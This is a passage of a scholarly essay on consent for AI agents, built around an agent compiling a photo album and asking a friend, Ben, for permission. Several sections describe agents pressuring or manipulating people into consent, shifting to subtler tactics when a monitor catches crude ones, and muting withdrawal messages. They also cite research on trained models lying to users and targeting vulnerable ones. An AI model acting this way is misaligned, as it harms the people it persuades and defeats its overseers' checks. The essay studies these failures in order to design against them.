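One response is to improve consent by making requests shorter and letting people change the terms. Singh wants agents to ask for consent explicitly without becoming tedious, even when consent is nuanced and depends on context. Another response is to let consent waive fewer duties. Even after users click "I agree", an agent's cost function could still penalize breaches of a company's duty not to expose them to fraud, just as a surgeon still owes a duty of care to a patient who has consented to surgery. The interest theory supports such penalties because people keep their interests even when they cannot protect them by refusing.

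Healey gives a different reply that explains what these clicks lack. He criticizes what he calls the *Gate Opener Model*, on which consent's main function is to give people control over whether others may enter their bodies, homes or private lives. He imagines a woman, Mary, whose husband, Ted, doesn't believe he needs her consent to have sex with her. Mary can raise a physical barrier against him at will. Something is badly wrong with their relationship because Ted gives her consent no weight, even though she controls what happens to her and can decide whether he would wrong her by touching her.

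On Healey's *Relational Model*, consent also lets people deal with each other in a valuable way. The person who needs consent treats it as a constraint when deciding what to do, and both people understand this. A defender of the Gate Opener Model could say that Ted is merely disrespectful, and that his disrespect has nothing to do with the purpose of consent. Healey answers that Ted can stop being disrespectful only by letting Mary's consent guide him, so the norms of consent must reflect her interest in more than control.

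A safety filter can be like Mary's barrier. Suppose a designer gives the agent a penalty weight of 2, at which it would post Ben's photo even if he refused, and then adds a filter that blocks the upload unless x_Ben is "yes". Ben then has complete control over whether the photo is posted, but his refusal doesn't guide the agent's choice. Whether that matters in itself depends on whether software can take part in a relationship. But it clearly matters whether Ana lets Ben's answer guide her. If she keeps looking for ways around the filter, Ben has reason to object even if the photo never goes up.

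Healey limits his claim mainly to close relationships such as friendship, and he allows that other interests may explain the norms of consent in arm's-length business. This makes the album a better case for consent than a software licence, since Ben knows Ana, the request concerns one picture, and he can refuse without losing anything he needs.

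## Acting when it is unclear whether consent was given

Suppose Ana's agent asked Ben about his photo last month and he replied, but a crash has since deleted the reply. The agent knows that he answered but not what he said, so it is unsure whether he consented. It might put the chance that he said yes at 96 per cent. If nobody had ever asked him, the agent might also predict a 96 per cent chance that he would say yes. But in that case, unless he had volunteered his consent, he certainly wouldn't have consented, and the only doubt would be about what he would say if asked.

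Ana's remarks can be relevant to either doubt. When she says "Ben told me on the phone that it's fine", she is reporting something Ben did, and if the report is true, he has already lifted the duty. When she says "Ben won't mind", she is only predicting what he would do. Neither remark should change x_Ben, since only Ben can do that, but her report of the phone call is evidence that the record is incomplete.

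The agent therefore needs two probabilities. The chance that Ben has already consented determines the expected penalty for posting, while the chance that he would consent if asked affects only the value of asking. With the usual rewards and a penalty weight of 24, an agent that has lost Ben's reply and thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that he refused expects a penalty of 0.96 for posting. Posting is worth 9.04 and asking 8.84, so it posts. If nobody has asked Ben, posting incurs the full penalty and is worth −14, while asking is still worth 8.84. An agent that stored a single "probability of consent" would post the photo in both cases.

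### Why a prediction is not consent

On communicative views, Ben has to give consent himself to lift the duty, so the agent's prediction that he would consent does not lift it, however accurate. If a good enough prediction could lift the duty, anyone with a good enough model of Ben would share his power over the photo. Similarly, a bank may correctly predict that a customer would sign a loan agreement, but the customer owes nothing under it until they sign. Ronald Dworkin said that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

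The mental view gives predictions more weight, but not enough to replace asking. If consent is a choice Ben makes in his own mind, the agent needs evidence that he has made it. A prediction of what he would choose if he thought about the photo doesn't show that he has thought about it.

Some engineers nevertheless build systems that act on predictions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions user by user. Five predict the permissions from context, such as the user's request, without asking the user to specify anything, and a sixth predicts them from a few of the user's past decisions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) objects that probabilistic predictions cannot guarantee that an agent obeys safety-critical limits. The communicative objection would remain even if the predictions were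 perfect. It is stronger for Ben than for Ana, because Ana can at least decide whether to use an agent that guesses her wishes.

### Emergencies and trivial acts

*Hypothetical consent* is the consent a person would give if asked, perhaps with full information and time to think. Someone *presumes* consent when they act on a belief about that answer without asking. Tacit consent, by contrast, is real consent given without words. If Ben has agreed with Ana that his silence until Friday means yes, and he has seen the message, his silence lifts the duty because he accepted that rule.

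Defenders of presumed consent usually start with an unconscious patient who will suffer serious harm without immediate surgery. They argue that doing what the patient would choose is the best available way to respect the patient's control over their own body. This explains why a surgeon should not give blood to a patient who carries a card refusing transfusions, even if the blood would save the patient's life. If the benefit alone justified treatment, the card would make no difference.

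A similar case arises with the album. Ben goes missing on a mountain, and the rescuers want a recent picture of him to show to forty volunteers. The agent should send the picture, because Ben would surely agree, he can't answer, and he is the one who would suffer from the delay.

Critics can accept this conclusion without accepting that anyone consented. On their view, Ben still has his claim, and the emergency justifies infringing it. The difference matters for the agent's records, because the agent owes Ben an explanation only if it has infringed his claim. The critics' view is safer for a designer to adopt, because it only requires the agent to send a message, and Ben will probably want to know who has his picture and whether they have deleted it.

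People do many trivial things without asking first, such as tapping a stranger on the shoulder to return a dropped glove or borrowing a pen from a colleague's desk. Defenders of presumed consent say that ordinary life would be impossible without it, and that asking would often be more of a nuisance than the act. But a shared convention can explain these cases without predicting whether a particular person would consent. People may tacitly accept the convention, or their claims may never have covered such small things. Ana's agent can rely on the same kind of convention when it makes a thumbnail of Ben's photo in her private folder.

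Publishing the photo isn't trivial in this sense, though an agent that handles thousands of pictures might classify it as trivial. Ben's claim is largely a right to decide how much a picture of him matters. An agent also repeats its acts far more often than a person who occasionally borrows a pen. The designer should therefore write a short list of acts that need no consent, rather than let the agent judge case by case which acts are trivial.

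### When to ask about a lost reply

Let q be the chance that Ben's lost reply was a refusal, and assume that he would repeat his answer if the agent asked again. Posting without asking is worth 10 − 24q, because the penalty applies only if he had refused. Asking leaves Ana with 9 after a yes and 5 after a no, so it is worth

9(1 − q) + 5q = 9 − 4q.

Leaving the photo out is worth 6. Posting beats asking when

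10 − 24q > 9 − 4q, which means q < 0.05,

and asking beats leaving the photo out when

9 − 4q > 6, which means q < 0.75.

| Chance that he had refused | Post | Ask | Leave out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.52 | 8.92 | 6 | Post |
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 6 | Post or ask |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 6 | Ask |
| 0.8 | −9.2 | 5.8 | 6 | Leave out |

If the agent knows nothing except that Ben refuses 40 per cent of such requests, q is 0.4 and it asks. Other traces of his reply can change this. Suppose the agent moves a photo into a "ready" folder after 90 per cent of acceptances and, by mistake, after 3 per cent of refusals. If it finds Ben's photo in that folder, Bayes' rule gives

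q = (0.4 × 0.03) / (0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.022.

The agent now posts without asking. In about one such case in 46, it will publish a photo that Ben had refused.

For any penalty weight λ above 4, posting beats asking when q, the chance of a refusal, is below 1/(λ − 4). With a weight of 5, the agent honours a refusal it can read, but if it has lost the reply, it never asks. Instead, it posts the photo if q is below 0.8 and leaves it out otherwise. The designer needs a weight of 104 to make the agent ask whenever q exceeds 1 per cent.

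A zero budget removes the need to choose a weight. Posting without asking has an expected cost of q, so the budget rules it out unless the agent is certain that Ben agreed. The agent asks whenever q is between 0 and 0.75, and leaves the photo out when q is above 0.75.

When a reply has been lost, a small positive budget has the unwelcome effect of leading the agent to post without asking. When the agent knew that nobody had asked Ben, it used such a budget to override his refusals instead. Posting without asking gains 1 + 4q over asking, for an expected cost of q, or 4 + 1/q per unit of cost. Overriding a refusal gains only 4 per unit. If q is 0.1 and the budget is 0.02, the agent posts without asking one time in five.

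Even the zero budget, taken literally, would make the agent ask Ben again after every yes, in case he had pressed the wrong button. The cost should therefore depend on the record, as c_Ben already does. The agent then treats a missing reply as "not asked" and counts the small chance that a recorded yes is wrong among the other risks of accident.

Ben may also not answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studies when software should hand a decision to a person. Earlier methods chose once between acting alone and waiting for the person. This failed badly in Electric Elves, a system whose agents rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group, because people sometimes didn't reply and their colleagues were left waiting. The paper instead has agents plan a sequence of steps, such as asking, postponing the meeting, and then asking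 again or deciding alone.

Ana's agent could likewise ask Ben, warn Ana that the album will be a day late, and publish when the day is over. In Electric Elves, the agent could end by making the decision itself, but Ana's agent can't decide for Ben. If he hasn't replied by then, it has to publish the album without his photo.

### Choosing which questions to ask

When fifty friends appear in a hundred pictures, the agent needs to choose its questions carefully. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how an agent can do this when it may interrupt its user only once. (This is Satinder Singh, not the Singh who proposed the criteria for valid consent.) In the paper's example, a robot has to cross an office to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot doesn't know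 which of these changes its user would mind.

They divide the features of the environment into three sets. The robot may change *free* features and must never change *locked* ones. It doesn't know whether it may change *unknown* features, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. It then looks for the best policy that never reaches a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. This is the same as giving each of those features a zero budget. In the album, "not asked" has the same cost as "no".

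The first algorithm, DomPolicies, identifies which questions could matter. It plans as if every unknown feature were free to change and records which ones the best policy changes. It then locks those features in various combinations, plans again, and adds any new features that the new policies change. It stops when it has checked every combination and found no new features. In the office, the carpet, two of the boxes and one of the doors matter. The third box does not, because the robot would have no reason to move it whatever the user said about the other features. The algorithm also skips combinations whose result it can infer from earlier ones, which in this example removes 11 of the 16.

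The second algorithm, MMRQ-k, chooses which k features to ask about. For each possible question, it calculates the largest regret, meaning the most value the robot could lose by not having asked a different question, and it picks the question with the smallest result. Suppose Ana's agent can ask only one person, and Ben's photo would add 4 to the album and Carla's 8. If it asks Ben, the worst case is that he refuses when Carla would have agreed, a regret of 8. If it asks Carla, the largest regret is 4, so it asks Carla.

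This rule doesn't account for how likely each person is to agree. If Carla agrees one time in ten and Ben six times in ten, asking Carla adds 0.8 on average and asking Ben adds 2.4. But if the agent asks the wrong person, only Ana is worse off, because the agent leaves out the photo of anyone it hasn't asked.

Zhang and his co-authors tested the method in over 1,500 trials on a grid of 36 squares with 10 randomly placed carpets. MMRQ-k found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. It did better than a greedy method that built up the question step by step, especially when the robot could ask about four features and all ten mattered. When the robot could ask about nearly everything, the choice of method made little difference.

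The 2018 work assumed that the robot already had one acceptable policy and was looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) dropped this assumption and gave the robot a probability that each feature is free. The robot asks one question at a time and tries to find an acceptable policy, or prove that none exists, in as few questions as possible on average.

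Their worked example fits the album. Suppose Ana needs a cover picture and has two candidates, one of Ben and Carla and one of Ben and another friend, Dan. Ben agrees with probability 0.5, and Carla and Dan with probability 0.6 each. Asking Ben first takes 1.7 questions on average, because his refusal rules out both pictures at once. Asking Carla or Dan first takes 2.24, even though each is more likely to agree than Ben.

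One of their heuristics finds this order by giving each person a score. Ana has no cover if Ben refuses, or if Carla and Dan both refuse, so there are two ways for the search to fail. The score is the chance of a yes times the share of these failures it would prevent, plus the chance of a no times the share of pictures it would rule out. Ben scores

0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75,

while Carla and Dan score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5 each. The heuristic can still go wrong. If Ben agrees with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, it starts with Ben and needs 2.71 questions on average, although asking the other two first needs only 2.09. A second heuristic, which estimates how many questions remain after each possible answer, gets this case right. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both came close to the best possible order and needed far less computing time than finding it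 exactly.

In both studies, a single user answers all the questions, and an answer about one feature gives no information about another. Asking the fewest questions overall about an album may mean asking Ben most of them, because he appears in the most pictures. The 2020 work leaves robots that serve several users for future research.

Recent work on agents that use software tools concentrates on when to ask the user for permission. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which checks each action before the agent takes it. It looks at what data the action reads, how sensitive the data are, where the results go and what the action changes. If a permission the user has already given covers the action in all four respects, the action goes ahead. Otherwise ConLeash asks the user to choose from narrower and broader permissions, and stores the choice as a reusable rule.

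Suppose Ben chooses "beach pictures, for these six friends" as the album's permission. The agent can then show another beach picture to four of them without asking, but it has to ask before putting one on a public page. The agent is relying on consent rather than prediction, because Ben chose how far the permission extends. If the agent widened the permission because people like Ben usually don't mind, it would be predicting again.

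On a benchmark of 984 recorded action sequences, ConLeash allowed 98.3 per cent of harmless actions without asking the user and caught 99.4 per cent of those that went beyond the user's permission. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such actions. Each of the 13 it missed could violate a claim like Ben's by showing a picture to someone he had not agreed to share it with.

### What repeated questions do to people

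People who are asked too many questions stop reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and argue that routine decisions encourage fast, automatic thinking and that people don't easily switch to careful thinking when an unusual request arrives. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents handling files. How users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. Some prompts also showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

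One remedy is to let people set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, and a second reviewed only those that a model passed on. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

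The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they gave less protection. The third group, which used the rules, blocked about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent for the group that was asked to approve every action. Participants in the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw, while the group with 18 prompts approved only 40 per cent.

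This counts against the simple idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. It doesn't show that fatigue is harmless, because a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show the effects of months of prompts. The comparison also has weaknesses. Yan assigned some members of the third group without randomization, and people who had set "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts about it, so those who answered were the people more willing to allow it.

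People may be more willing to give standing permission when it is narrow. In a study of 16 people by Li and colleagues, participants granted standing permissions 3.5 times as often when these had limits as when they covered a whole tool. Ben might refuse "any photo, any time" but accept "group photos, for these six friends, until the end of the year". A standing refusal is also useful, because the agent then leaves him out without asking.

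Batch approval, where one message covers many pictures, is another way to save time. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve people's ability to stop such actions as much once they were visible. This gives some support for showing Ben the whole selection before the agent posts anything. He should be able to answer for each picture separately, and any picture he skips should stay at "not asked", because one tap on "approve all" is weak evidence that he consented to the twenty-ninth photo.

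These studies tested people supervising agents that worked for them, whereas Ben gets less out of the album than Ana does, and if ten of his friends use agents, he may hear from all ten. So far, the deduction for asking has covered only Ana's delay. Suppose the designer subtracts another 1 for the trouble to Ben, making asking worth 8 − 4q. With a penalty weight of 24, the agent then posts without asking whenever q is below 0.1, twice the earlier limit. The extra deduction is meant to spare Ben trouble, but it makes the agent more willing to risk wronging him. Under a zero budget, its only effect is to lower the threshold for leaving his photo out, which the agent now does once q exceeds 0.5.

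## Keeping the agent from pressing people into consent

The calculations so far have treated Ben's chance of saying yes to a request, 0.6, as something the agent cannot change. But an agent that writes its own messages can change it. It can ask him three times in an hour, tell him that everyone else has agreed, or mention how disappointed Ana will be. Suppose that pressing Ben like this takes longer than a plain request, so that it subtracts 1.5 from the album's value instead of 1, but raises his chance of saying yes to 0.95. Pressing is then worth

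0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 − 1.5 = 8.3,

compared with 7.4 for a plain request. The agent still honours the occasional refusal and posts Ben's photo only after a yes, so c_Ben is always zero. Neither a larger penalty weight nor a budget of zero discourages pressing, because there is no recorded cost for them to act on.

The agent has this incentive because the cost now depends on consent, which makes a yes worth 4 more than a no. Pressing is worthwhile for the agent whenever it raises Ben's chance of agreeing by more than 0.5/4, or 12.5 percentage points. If pressing took no longer than a plain request, any increase would be enough. Some ways of pressing people amount to coercion or deception, which can make consent invalid. Pestering and appeals to guilt are harder to classify, but the agent has the same incentive to use them.

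### What language models can get people to do

Language models can already persuade people in writing better than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. Debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

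In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their position is closer to Ben's, since they gave something up because somebody asked. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and contained far more checkable claims. The accuracy of those claims made little difference, and participants mostly couldn't judge it. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A designer could therefore limit Ana's agent to one message of about fifty words, but that would still leave plenty of room for pressure, since the coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points.

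These experiments don't show that a model could raise Ben's chance of agreeing to 0.95, because they measured shifts on an opinion scale, not the probability of agreeing to a request, and the participants were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective, so Ben might be easier to persuade than the participants were.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that a person can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses the person's ability to weigh them. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model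 that had the hidden goal but was not told to use those techniques and was told not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

In the conversations about public policy, an automated judge looked for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of the first model's responses and in 8.8 per cent of the second's. The second figure is more relevant to the album, because Ana's agent would need Ben's consent to reach its goal but would have no instructions to manipulate him.

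Training can make this worse. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging harmful plans when the user would approve. Even when only 2 per cent of the users in a simulated therapy chat rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognize those users and give them such answers, while behaving properly with everyone else.

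No real people took part in the study, and newer models may behave differently. But Williams and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the feedback, not the training method, and Ana's agent could get feedback with the same flaw. If it learned from which requests people agreed to, it might learn to press the friends who give in and ask the others plainly. An inspector who read a random sample of its messages would probably see nothing wrong.

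### Refusing to count pressed consent

One remedy is to change the update rule so that a yes obtained by pressing leaves x_Ben at "not asked". If the designer could recognize pressure every time, pressing would be worth only 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. Suppose instead that a check on the agent's messages catches a share d of pressed answers before the agent posts anything. Pressing brings a yes 95 per cent of the time, and each yes that the check rejects loses Ana 4, so pressing is worth

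8.3 − 0.95 × 4 × d = 8.3 − 3.8d.

This falls below 7.4 once d exceeds 0.9/3.8, or about 24 per cent, so a fairly poor check is enough to make the agent ask plainly.

The required rate is low only because Ben was likely to agree anyway. If he would agree to a plain request only one time in ten, the agent's best alternative is to leave his photo out at a cost of 6, and the check has to catch 61 per cent of pressed answers. If his photo is also worth 12 to Ana instead of 4, the check has to catch 85 per cent. So the people who most need protection from pressure are the hardest to protect this way. The check also has to be quick, because if it detects the pressure a week later, the agent can take the photo down, but six friends will already have seen it.

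The agent can also look for kinds of pressure that the check misses. Suppose a subtler approach raises Ben's chance of agreeing only to 0.85, at the same cost of 1.5, and the check catches it 5 per cent of the time. The subtler approach is then worth about 7.7, more than a plain request. If the check catches 30 per cent of crude pressing, crude pressing is worth less than 7.2, so the agent switches to the subtler approach.

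Williams and colleagues saw this kind of shift when they used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, the filter stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and this behavior was harder to detect.

Counting known techniques in an agent's messages may also be a poor way to measure how much the messages influence people. In Akbulut and colleagues' tests on public policy, both models changed beliefs more often than the cards did. The two models did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs, although one used the eight techniques more than three times as often as the other.

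### Removing the gain from changing Ben's mind

The designer could instead leave pressed consent valid and change how the agent values it. If the agent has to value pressing as though Ben's chance of saying yes had stayed at 0.6, pressing is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 − 1.5 = 6.9.

Pressuring Ben now brings the agent only a longer delay, so it asks plainly. This remedy is attractive against subtle pressure because nobody has to recognize the pressure in a message. However, it requires an estimate of what Ben would have said without pressure.

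The theory behind this uses *causal influence diagrams*, which represent the agent's decision, its utility and everything relevant in between as points joined by arrows from cause to effect. The album has two paths:

how the agent asks → Ben's answer → value of the album

how the agent asks → delay → value of the album

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to work out which variables an agent has reason to influence. Their own example is a system that recommends posts and could get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. They define an *instrumental control incentive* using a counterfactual. Let U be the agent's utility and X the variable in question. For an alternative action a, let U_{X_a} be the utility the agent would get if X turned out as it would have under a, while everything else followed from the agent's actual choice. The agent has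 an instrumental control incentive over X if, given what it can observe,

E[U_{X_a}] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy. In the album, the optimal policy is to press Ben, with an expected utility of 8.3. If the agent presses him but his answer turns out as it would have after a plain request, the expected utility is 6.9. The two numbers differ, so the agent has an incentive to control Ben's answer. The 6.9 that reveals the incentive is also the value that the remedy assigns to pressing.

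When the agent makes a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive over X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path runs through that outcome. If the designer removes the path through Ben's mind from the agent's objective, the agent may still influence Ben, but it will not do so to get a yes.

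Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to train an agent in this way. They call a part of the environment *delicate* if its desired state is hard to specify and it is easy to manipulate harmfully. People's political beliefs are one example. A *path-specific objective* counts the effects of the agent's actions on its reward, except those that pass through the delicate part.

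They illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path brings a reward of 1 and a short path would bring 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

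If the person falls into the river by accident, however, the second agent does take the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, but it isn't when the agent is relying on somebody's consent. If Ana has bullied Ben into saying yes, or the agent's message was pushier than anyone intended, the agent didn't set out to pressure Ben but will still act on his yes. The designer therefore needs both the path-specific objective, which removes the agent's reason to press Ben, and the update rule, which stops the agent from relying on consent given under pressure that happened anyway.

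### What counts as uninfluenced consent

The agent never asks Ben if his answer is treated as delicate, which seems the obvious choice. It then calculates as if there were a 0.6 chance that Ben had said yes, whatever it does, so asking him only wastes time. Not asking appears to be worth 8.4 and asking 7.4. The record still reads "not asked" when it is time to post, so Ana gets the album without Ben's photo.

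The designer should instead protect Ben's *inclination*, meaning how he would answer if the agent asked him plainly. The agent still gets credit for asking, because Ben can't answer unless he is asked, but it gets none for changing what his answer would be. Asking plainly is then worth 7.4, pressing 6.9 and not asking 6. During training on simulated friends, the designer could score each request by how the friend would have answered a plain one.

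The agent then needs a baseline for Ben's inclination, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set one. The designer can simulate what would have happened if the agent had followed a trustworthy policy, which in the album would mean predicting Ben's reply to a standard request. The designer can also use a rule for how the delicate part normally develops, which would be a rate based on Ben's past answers. Or the designer can freeze the delicate part at its present value, which would be Ben's inclination before the agent first wrote to him.

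Freezing Ben's inclination makes the agent ignore good influence as well as bad. Suppose Ben doesn't know who would see the photo. A longer message, which subtracts 1.2 from the agent's score, explains that only six friends can see it and raises his chance of agreeing to 0.8. This message is worth 8.0, but with his inclination frozen at 0.6, the agent values it at 7.2. It therefore sends the bare request, worth 7.4, and Ben has to decide without knowing who the viewers are. The designer wants Ben's consent to be informed, but the baseline removes the agent's reason to inform him.

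Raising the baseline to 0.8 isn't enough by itself, because the agent can then send the bare request, which appears to be worth 8.2, and take credit for an explanation it never gave. The update rule must also count a yes only if the request stated the picture, the viewers and the end date. The bare request is then worth 5 and the full one 8.0. If adding pressure to the full request subtracts another 0.5, the pressured request is worth only 7.5.

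Somebody still has to decide what a fair request contains, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give reasons to doubt that any formula could decide this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process with a variable θ for a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the state. They say a policy influences the person if the possible trajectories of θ have different probabilities than they would if the agent did nothing.

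In the paper's main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one gives a reward of −100 because Bob hates it, but it also turns him into a believer, so each later one gives a reward of 100. If the agent scores each action by the preferences Bob has at the time and plans over three or more steps, it will always convert him.

The paper compares eight ways to choose which preferences should count, and finds that each either permits influence people may not want or makes the agent too cautious to be useful. It is about the person the agent serves, but the same choices arise for Ben.

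| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong for Ben |
|---|---|
| Ben's at each moment | Pressing pays if he is content for long enough afterwards |
| Ben's at the end | Pressing pays if he ends up content, however unwilling he was |
| Ben's at the start | A good reason to change his mind counts for nothing |
| Ben's as it would have developed without the agent | Anything he could learn only from the agent counts for nothing |
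| Ben's at each moment, with the agent forbidden to change it | The agent may not even tell him who will see the photo |
| Ben's now, ignoring all later steps | Pressing pays if it works at once |
| Ben's in one condition that the designer picks | The designer has to defend that choice |
| Every judgement Ben might come to hold, none of which may find the outcome worse than if the agent did nothing | One possible objection keeps the photo offline |

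An agent that judges its actions by someone's initial preferences may still influence that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition encourages him to write until he becomes a poet, and he then dislikes being one.

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for consent, because if nobody asks Ben, he has nothing to answer. The baseline suggested here instead treats the answer he would give to a full and fair request, with time to think, as the one that counts. One can defend that choice by arguing that consent should be informed and free, but mathematics alone can't justify it. Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. For a single photo, a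 standard request that both Ana and Ben would consider fair is probably good enough.

Even with a good baseline, the method depends on two assumptions. The first is that Ben's inclination is *stable*, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence him is unlikely to do so harmfully by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommendation system, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, and some drift occurred even with random recommendations. Similarly, Ben may find it awkward to refuse anything from Ana because she is a friend, and changing the agent's objective will not change that.

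The other assumption is that the designer can estimate what would have happened without the influence. For one message, the designer could estimate how often people like Ben agree by running an experiment with plain requests. In an exchange of several messages, Ben's mood affects what the agent writes and the agent's replies affect his mood, so experiments alone cannot in general identify the effect along one path. The designer then needs a simulation or stronger assumptions, which is a further reason to limit the agent to a single request.

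### Keeping withdrawal possible

After Ben has agreed, the agent gains by keeping him from changing his mind. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance he will withdraw before Sunday's upload. If he does, Ana loses 4, so preventing a withdrawal is worth up to 0.4 to the agent. It could argue with Ben when he tries to withdraw. Silence is a good baseline for this kind of pressure, because Ben has started the exchange and the agent only needs to confirm that it will leave his photo out.

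The agent could also mute the conversation, so that Ben's message never reaches the record and c_Ben stays at zero. A penalty for ignoring withdrawals wouldn't help, because none would arrive. Or the agent could post the photo on a site that never deletes anything. Ben would lose the power to take his photo back, but if he never changed his mind, the agent would incur no penalty. The designer therefore needs a requirement about what Ben *could* do, whatever he actually does.

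Skalse and Abate call requirements of this kind *modal*. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can follow without ever returning. An ordinary reward depends only on the state and the action, but a modal reward, written R◇(s, a, τ), also depends on the transition function τ, which determines what is possible from each state.

Their Theorem 3 shows that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order as the modal reward, because the designer can compute R◇ for that environment and use those values as the reward. It also shows that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward doesn't really depend on τ.

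For example, a designer who knows Ana's website could assign a cost of 0 to posting the photo on her page, which has a delete button, and a cost of 1 to sending it in a newsletter, which nobody can recall. If the website later removes the delete button, the cost of posting there should rise, but it stays at 0. It would rise if the agent recalculated it from its current model of the website.

Skalse and Abate's theorem is about what the agent can do. Applying it to what Ben can do is an inference they do not draw, and it requires care because a transition function has only the agent's actions as inputs and averages over whatever Ben does. Suppose two websites differ only in that a deletion request from Ben would work on the first and fail on the second, and suppose he would never send one. Every policy then leads to the same events with the same probabilities on both sites, so they have the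 same transition function. Neither an ordinary reward nor a modal reward that depends on that function can differ between the two sites.

The designer has to add Ben's possible acts to the model as a separate input b, so that the next state is s′ with probability T(s, a, b, s′). The model can then show what would happen if Ben withdrew, even if he never does. A cost for keeping withdrawal open could be

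c_open(s, a) = 1 if, after action a, nothing Ben could do would keep his photo offline or bring it down within a day, and 0 otherwise.

A zero budget for c_open rules out the muted conversation and the site that never deletes. If Ben has knowingly agreed to a fixed term, the cost should not apply until the term ends. The cost also can't cover copies his friends have saved, so when the agent asks for Ben's consent, it should mention that they can save the photo.

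Ben may have more reason to withdraw his consent if he gave it because of a persuasive message. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again five to ten months after the policy conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. If a message persuaded Ben to agree in June, he may well think differently by winter, but his photo will still be on Ana's page and he may have forgotten that he can withdraw. The agent could send him one reminder after a few months, with a link that takes the photo down.

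## Establishing who authorized the agent's action

A link that takes Ben's photo down is useful only if the agent can tell that Ben clicked it. So far we have assumed that every message comes from the person it appears to come from, and that Ana asked for the album. A deployed agent can't assume either, so before it posts anything, it has to establish whether its principal authorized the post and whether the person whose right is at stake consented to it.

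Ana can answer the first question, because the agent uses her account, her folder and her money. She can't answer the second for Ben unless he has made her his representative, for instance by telling the agent "Ask Ana about pictures of me".

| Did Ana authorize it? | Did Ben consent? | Example | Whom the agent wrongs |
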